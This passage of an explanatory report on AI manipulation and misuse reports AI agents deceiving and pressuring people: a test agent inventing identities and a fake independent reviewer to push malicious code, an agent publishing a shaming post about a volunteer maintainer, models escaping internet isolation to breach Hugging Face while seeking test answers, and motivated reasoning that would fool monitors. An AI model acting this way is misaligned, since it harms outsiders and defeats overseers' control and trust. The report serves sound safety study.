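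Claude's part of the operation came to about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. If Claude wrote all of them, replacing it would have taken about 230 people, assuming each wrote one message a minute for 12 hours every day. A model handled most of the conversation. Insiders had said in 2024 and 2025 that this was still too expensive. The studio took money through small purchases instead of a single large theft, so it didn't need the skilled staff who handle the last stage of an investment scam.

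Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible within a conversation. Companion app users know they are talking to a program, but these users thought they were paying for a chance to meet someone. The model's written reasoning sometimes identified the harm, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

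Anthropic chooses notable cases for its reports, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are. Companies also see only what happens on their own services. Schneier and Raghavan pointed out in 2023 that a scammer could run a smaller model on a laptop, where no company would see it. Company reports may therefore miss the most automated scams, but this isn't evidence that there are many.

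### How much of the money is lost because of language models

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses. Another $3 billion came from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically impersonates a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Romance and confidence fraud accounted for $929 million, but this probably leaves out many romance scams that end in a fake investment.

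For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total reported losses. This figure doesn't measure the losses caused by language models. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains that the AI scammers use includes cloned voices, fake videos and forged identity documents. A complaint may also mention AI only because the victim suspects it was used, or because it played a minor part in a scam that would have worked without it.

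SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the number of frauds involving AI, because few victims can know whether a model translated or wrote the messages they received. If all scam workers use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed, models played some part in a large share of these losses. But models may have caused less than $893 million in additional losses, because a worker who drafts replies with ChatGPT may take the same savings from the same victim as they would have without it, only faster.

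Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. The AI complaints would explain only about a fifth of that increase, even if every dollar in them was an additional loss. Undetected use of models could explain more, but so could changes unrelated to AI. The number of complaints rose by 17%, according to figures in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, but the totals don't show how much of that rise came from more crime and how much from more reporting.

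The sceptical view therefore fairly describes most known cases, but scams could still reach more people. If the time spent on conversation is what limits scams, workers who save time on one victim can use it to pursue another. How many more people they reach depends on whether something else becomes the limit, such as the cost of advertisements, the availability of the senior staff who take the money, or banks that block payments.

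Comparing losses across languages could help show whether models bring in new victims or only save labour. Insiders said that ChatGPT let them write fluently in Arabic, Portuguese, Italian and other languages. If models bring in new victims, losses since 2023 should have grown faster in countries whose languages few scam workers speak than in countries scammers could already reach, whereas growth should be similar if models only save labour. Police figures would allow a rough comparison, although countries also differ in how many victims report fraud and how well banks stop suspicious payments.

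## Models that pressure people to complete a task: the UK test of July 2026

In the scams, people used models to get money, but in July 2026 a model tried to deceive strangers without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, released the following month, describes how this happened during a test of how well models can break into computer networks.

The institute runs such tests on a "cyber range", a simulated network in which an agent works alone over many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. From 25 to 28 July it was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure the most the models could do. On the morning of 28 July its security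 staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed the agents' activity, which comprised more than 212,000 messages according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The review found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long effort by a single agent, so the one-in-five figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would start something like this by itself.

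### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. While searching the internet, the Mythos 5 agent found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and presented it as a fix for a crash. The agent then needed a maintainer to approve the change.

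Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the 34.5-hour timeline from the institute's technical report. The agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as someone who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to post this a few minutes after the denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered carrying on under a new identity.

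The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The fake reviewer is a form of social proof, which the sales models in the bookshop also used when they cited a book's popularity. Here the agent invented both the reviewer and the opinion. This is manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, whatever the model's intentions. It probably failed in part because people could read the code themselves instead of relying on the reviewer's word, whereas the target of a romance scam has nothing comparable to inspect.

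### Manipulation as a step in a task

In most earlier cases, models manipulated people because an operator instructed them to or because training rewarded it. In the UK test, the agent's plan required a stranger's consent, so the agent wrote whatever might get that consent. UK AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task". Many harmless tasks also depend on someone's consent, such as getting a refund or an earlier appointment, and an agent could pressure people in those too.

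Calling the attacks "unrequested" needs some qualification, because the agents' task was to attack a simulated network, and tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it did not think models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once he knew that the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled the filters.

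He is right that these conditions made the attacks possible. They don't fully explain why a model would deceive people, since in some runs the agent did so even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. They also limit what we can conclude from the test about ordinary use, because the public can't buy these models in this configuration. The institute has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

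In other cases disclosed that summer, including the break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, agents also reached real systems during tests. According to The Record, the UK case differed because the agent relied more on deceiving people than on technical methods.

### Did the model treat the maintainer as a real person?

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet connection.

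A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software occasionally replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Using each edited summary, they let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it direct questions about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

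With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions giving strong evidence that someone would get hurt. The researchers then added a section that explicitly said not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put a prohibition in the system prompt, where it might work better than it did in a summary.

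Asking a model about right and wrong is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do during a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may work less well on long tasks than on direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this. A simpler possibility is that the question prompts the model to think about right and wrong when it otherwise wouldn't. Across the models that attacked, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the attacking runs.

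When Mythos 5 gave reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, they were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". Here the term describes a pattern in the model's text, whether or not the model wants anything. The pattern matters for safety because a monitoring program that checks the reasoning for bad behaviour would find an innocent explanation.

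In the same replays, five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked after saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that this might be a test of its behaviour, so it may not show the same restraint in real work.

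Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This makes Mythos 5 look much more exceptional than the institute's results do. The difference may be partly due to where the replays started, because in the institute's version the other models took over a plan that Mythos 5 had already made and didn't have to think of the attack themselves. The institute also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, and again found that Mythos 5 was not the only one to attack outsiders.

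### The agent that attacked a volunteer in February

Five months before the UK test, an agent put public pressure on a software maintainer outside the laboratory. Shambaugh describes the incident first-hand in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. For any new code, the project requires a human who understands it to take part in the submission. When an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, Shambaugh closed the request.

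The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". To write it, the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched for personal information, but it also made up some of the details. Shambaugh considers the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It didn't work, and the agent later posted an apology.

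The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He said that he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it appeared, and that he gave the agent little day-to-day guidance. Shambaugh believes him, but an anonymous statement isn't proof. The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. So the agent had been set up to be assertive, even if nobody requested the attack. The operator left it running for six days after the post went up.

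Unlike the agent in the UK test, MJ Rathbun didn't pretend to be human, and its post was closer to intimidation than deception. Coercion is a bigger concern with agents than with ordinary chatbots because an agent that can publish can damage a person's reputation. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder. A maintainer with more to hide than Shambaugh, or less patience, might have accepted the code to avoid the trouble.

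### Yudkowsky's box games

Both agents failed. An older argument holds that a far more capable system would succeed using only text. It began as a reply to people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe on an isolated computer. To be useful, such an AI must still give someone answers. If that person can also release the AI, it might persuade them to do so.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about AI, used a game to try to show that a confined AI could talk a person into releasing it. He played the AI, and the gatekeeper was someone who was sure that no AI could persuade them. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won one and lost two, and then stopped.

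The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so only the results are public. Yudkowsky has denied using a special trick, but without transcripts outsiders can't tell whether he won with arguments that a real AI could use. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have decided that a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously, which would be a reason to lose a game but not to release an actual AI. Five games against volunteers also can't give a success rate. They show at most that some confident people changed their minds in a few hours of typing, when they had little or nothing to lose.

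### The dispute over superpersuasion

Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. People who share this expectation often cite exceptionally persuasive humans, such as Jim Jones. More than 900 members of his Peoples Temple died in Guyana in 1978 after he told them to drink poison. The deaths show that people can come under extreme influence, but they are better evidence of what a whole environment can do than of what words can do. Jones had years, an isolated settlement and armed guards, and his followers were the small minority of his listeners who had chosen to join him.

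Sceptics reply that no one has ever been shown to persuade most people of something they were set against. Even the best preachers and salesmen fail with most of the people they approach. In the British contests, elite debaters moved opinion only a few points more than ordinary survey-takers did. This suggests that the limit on persuasion depends more on the listener than on the speaker. It doesn't prove that the best humans are near that limit, because much greater persuasive ability may be possible. Still, believers in superpersuasion need a reason to expect a much higher limit, and general intelligence alone isn't enough.

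The sceptics also doubt that a model could learn the skill. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won. Written arguments are plentiful, but they rarely come with a record of whether the reader changed their mind, and even more rarely with a record of what the reader then did. The *Science* researchers had such records, but training on them made commercial models only slightly more persuasive. A company with a billion users could collect far more data, though mostly on what people like and whether they return. Training on simulated people would be cheaper, and it has taught a small model to manipulate simulated users. But Shen and colleagues found that language models predict real changes of belief only moderately well, so a model trained this way might learn to persuade other models rather than people.

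Patience is a stronger argument for worrying about manipulation, because current models already have it. The agent in the UK test kept trying for more than a day, and the dating-app studio used Claude to talk to tens of thousands of people. But months of daily contact might also make people bored or suspicious.

The case for concern also doesn't depend on superpersuasion. Suppose any of 100 employees could give a system the access it needs, and it has a 1% chance of persuading each one. If the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling the chance per employee to 2% raises this to 87%. An advantage too small to matter in an election could therefore matter a great deal to a company that relies on each employee's judgement.

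However, the calculation fails if people talk to each other. The first employee to report a strange request makes the other 99 more careful, as the public warning about malware might have done in July. People also have habits that protect them even when they can't win the argument, such as putting off the decision, asking a colleague or not replying. Organisations turn such habits into rules, for example by requiring two people to approve a payment. The agent tried to get around this kind of habit by using a second account to supply the second opinion itself. A rule that both reviewers must be known to the project would have stopped this, however well the agent wrote.

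Models now lead expert human persuaders by a few points in text chats, but the lead disappears when the models have to write at human speed and length. The advantage seems to come more from volume than from a new kind of influence. If the trend in the *Science* study continued, even a thousandfold increase in training computation would add only about 5 points. Neither result suggests that superpersuasion is close, but both come from single conversations, mostly about policies in which the participants had little at stake, and a future system might persuade by means that current models don't use.

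The same averages are of little use for estimating the risk from a few key people. An average shift of 10 points on a policy question doesn't show how many guards out of 1,000 would open a door they had orders to keep shut. The UK test doesn't show this either. It was not designed to measure persuasion, and one well-placed person in it refused. A better experiment would be a version of the box game with published transcripts. Gatekeepers would receive a substantial sum if they held out, some would face a model and others a skilled human, and the conversations would last weeks instead of hours. Researchers would report the share of gatekeepers who gave in. Only some gatekeepers should be free to consult a colleague, which would show how much protection comes from the individual and how much from the people around them.

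## Help with weapons and cyberattacks: the larger threats through the same text channel

Persuasion fails when the reader refuses, as the software maintainer did in the UK test. The most serious harms people fear from a model's text don't depend on persuading anyone, because the user already wants the help or a computer executes the text.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models produced only text, but software ran it as commands, so no person had to read it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI had missed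 warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

With biological weapons, much more has to happen between the text and the harm. Instructions for producing a virus cause no harm until someone with equipment, materials and some skill follows them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The randomised trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience.

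From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed.

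The researchers gave 77 people internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Everyone received four hours of training in using a model before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), so the models brought no visible benefit on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. They also succeeded at it about six days sooner, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

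Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect may have been anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

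Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, the people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why the trial doesn't settle what current models can do

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the true success rate is 6.6% without models, the main result is compatible with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with them.

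The models also dated from mid-2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' chats and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*), so the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but that may still not be enough for a beginner to finish the work, and nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with them.

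Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without a model grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. But very few people completed the whole sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory. A real attempt would also involve obtaining the materials and setting up the laboratory, which the trial left out.

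However, a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and might use the models better than the participants did. For instance, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, which lets experts try far more designs. But there are far fewer experts than beginners, and the danger depends on whether any experts want to cause harm, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

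### What developers said about their own models in 2026

Developers assess their own models for dangerous abilities before release, sometimes with outside experts, but they also want to sell those models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

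Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, though it finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached it. It concluded that the model falls short of the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Some of Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from a harmless exercise in planning how to protect a crop from disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams finished in 16 hours, and reviewers estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But no team worked without the model to test that estimate, and with only three teams in each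 group, the difference between the groups may depend largely on who was in them.

In another test, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs would work. These exercises measured planning, whereas Hong and colleagues measured practical work. A model could help greatly with planning and still do little to help a beginner with the practical work.

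Anthropic also treated a later model, Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, as having reached only the lower threshold. In September it judged the same of Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticises the evidence on Mythos 5.1 because the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, Anthropic could have overestimated the danger as easily as underestimated it.

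A company can also gain from calling its model dangerous, because this advertises how capable the model is. But Anthropic gave up some business because of its assessment. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. This suggests that Anthropic believes its assessment, though the assessment could still be wrong.

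Anthropic also blocked legitimate research, because harmful requests can look like ordinary science. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biology research. These cases show that the concern is not purely hypothetical, but a risky experiment doesn't prove that anyone planned to cause harm. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

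The developers' claims about cyberattacks are stronger. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

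OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and reports that it is harder to trick into misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, which makes the model harder to monitor.

These are OpenAI's own findings too, but outsiders can check claims about cyberattacks more easily than claims about biology, because a test on a computer shows whether an attack works. The Hugging Face break-in is also evidence from real systems. An internal model, not Astra, was mainly responsible for it, and OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

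### What remains of the reassurance that it only outputs text

Anthropic's document on Mythos 5 warns about weapons but also contains the sentence "The model outputs text only." That limit is some reassurance about biological weapons, because someone still has to obtain the materials and do the work, which most beginners in the trial could not complete. Each physical step also takes time and gives other people a chance to notice.

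This is less reassuring when the user already has a laboratory and trained staff. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Such an attacker would face few of the obstacles that held the students back.

Limiting a model to text offers little protection against cyberattacks, because commands and code are text. Safety depends on what the developer connects the model to and which commands it can run without approval. The break-in in July showed that isolating a model from the internet can fail when the model is good at finding flaws in that isolation.

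### How to compare a frequent small harm with a rare great one

To compare a chatbot that misleads millions of people slightly with one that might help cause an epidemic, we need to know how many people each harm affects, how badly it affects them, whether it can be undone, how likely it is, and how good the evidence is. A simple calculation combines three of these:

expected harm per year = probability × people affected × loss per person

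As with the fraud losses, only harm that the model adds should count.

The table uses invented numbers. It measures losses in healthy years of life, so that deaths and smaller harms have a common unit.

| Invented figures | Everyday manipulation | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that models cause it in a given year | 100% | 0.1% |
| People affected | 10 million | 1 million |
| Healthy years lost per person | 0.01 (about four days) | 40 |
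| Expected loss in healthy years | 100,000 | 40,000 |

With these numbers, everyday manipulation does 2.5 times as much expected harm as the epidemic. The ranking reverses if the probability of the epidemic is above 0.25%, and nobody knows that probability well enough to say whether it is.

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, informed people disagreed widely about a similar probability. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

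These forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so the probability that models add should be lower. But if the same range applied to the invented example, the expected loss from the epidemic would be 2,000 to 400,000 healthy years, or between one-fiftieth and four times the loss from everyday manipulation.

Doubling any of the three numbers in the formula doubles the result, so the ranking usually depends most on the number with the widest range. It also depends on how one handles the disagreement. Someone who considers 0.005% and 1% equally likely would use their average, about 0.5%, and rank the epidemic first, while someone who uses 0.1% as a single best guess would rank everyday manipulation first.

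The biology trial changed the forecasts only a little. Before learning the result, the median forecaster had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. In the follow-up survey, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. Even that increase would be much smaller than the original differences between forecasters. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial result and each other's forecasts.

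The formula leaves out whether people can undo the harm. A bank can sometimes refund a victim of fraud, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but nobody can reverse a death. Developers can also learn from a common harm and correct their mistakes, but the first epidemic might kill a million people before they learned anything. These are reasons to do more about the rare harm than its expected loss alone would justify. There should also be some evidence that the disaster could happen, because otherwise any imagined disaster could outrank a harm that people are already suffering.

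A smaller harm can be worth dealing with first if it is easier to prevent. The developer of a companion app could almost immediately, and with little effort, stop it from pleading with users who say goodbye. That would be worth doing even if an epidemic were by far the greater danger.

### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that talk of an AI catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. They also see a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the debate, since executives are more comfortable discussing a distant disaster than the faults of their current products.

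The best evidence against this view concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people still cared about present harms after hearing about catastrophic ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* puts the study's sample at 10,800 people and argues that one concern about AI usually adds to another instead of replacing it. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

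This answers the claim about public concern, but companies and governments have limited staff and money, so they can still neglect present harms. An engineer who spends a month on a biology filter can't spend that month improving replies to suicidal users. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for both kinds of harm and found that some of their responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It dealt with this largely by changing its own chatbot's system prompt. A developer can therefore test for both, but the tests don't show how it divides its staff between them.

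Some safeguards help with both kinds of harm. Independent testers can look for manipulation as well as dangerous knowledge, and records of an agent's actions help investigators whether it deceived a volunteer or broke into a server. But a filter for biology questions doesn't protect someone whose chatbot encourages a delusion. Finding out whether attention to catastrophe is crowding out attention to present harm would require comparing what developers spend on each and which harms would lead them to stop a release.

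## Where developers and lawmakers rank manipulation

AI companies and governments also have to compare everyday manipulation with rare disasters when they decide what to test for and what to forbid. The large developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI and Google both list help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they disagree about persuasion.

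### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It dropped the category in April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

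- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't say which of them it fails. Severity is the most likely one. Americans reported losing about $21 billion to all internet crime in 2025, roughly a tenth of $200 billion, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only a small part of those losses. A stolen election might be a disaster too, but its harm would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

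OpenAI's case is weaker on whether the harm is new. The criterion also counts harm that AI makes possible at a new scale or cost, even when the harm itself, such as fraud or propaganda, is old. The dating-app studio that had Claude pose as thousands of people at once may qualify.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework still covers a small part of the subject, because it lists "long-range autonomy" as an ability to research, and this includes tricking people where an attack requires it. That would cover an agent like the one that invented a reviewer in the UK test, but not a chatbot that flatters its users.

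Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, accepted some of the revision, but in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for research under the framework. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. The same article quotes an anonymous safety researcher who found the change reasonable because persuasion is vaguer than weapons risks and hard to test before release.

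The choice matters because a tracked ability can delay a release, while a usage policy mostly restrains customers and does little about what a model learns in training. Ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released the flattering update to ChatGPT that it soon withdrew. Tests under the old category might not have caught that update either, since measuring how well a model changes people's minds doesn't show how readily it agrees with them.

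### Google DeepMind's threshold and Anthropic's approach

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

The April 2026 revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to add safeguards and explain in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable.

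Google recommends the same protection against theft for a model at this threshold as for one that reaches its thresholds on weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against stricter protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. For weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of ability that could cause significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, so most of the cases in the bookshop or on companion apps would fall below anything it tracks.

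Google's threshold is also hard to apply. Google classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, which fits a propagandist or a fraudster better than a chatbot that learned to flatter without anyone intending it. The threshold also gives no number, so an outsider can't tell how large a change in beliefs would count as "substantial". Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a good deal.

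Anthropic's framework apparently had no persuasion category in April 2025, since Mowshowitz complained that the other developers' frameworks lacked one. But the company did publish a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024, and its staff later helped count the conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality. Such research can reveal a problem, but unlike a threshold, it doesn't commit a company to delaying a model.

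### What Google DeepMind's experiments found

Google DeepMind's tests draw on the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which used Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The others discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of these people, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear and guilt. For the other half, they instructed it not to deceive or make things up.

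The table covers people who at first leaned against the option that the cards or the model promoted. It shows the share who ended up favoring that option, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Read cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

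On investments and policy, a conversation with a model that had a hidden goal was enough to get people to switch, and telling the model to manipulate made no clear difference to how many did. On supplements, the model that was told not to deceive did no better than the cards. Participants found the chatbot repetitive on this topic, possibly because of its safety training on health. The cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary users.

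Some people also acted on their new views. After talking to the manipulative model about investments, 62% of people put part of a small bonus into the mix of funds they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the policy study, 40% of those who talked to the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The model had no clear effect on donations or on paying for a trial of a supplement.

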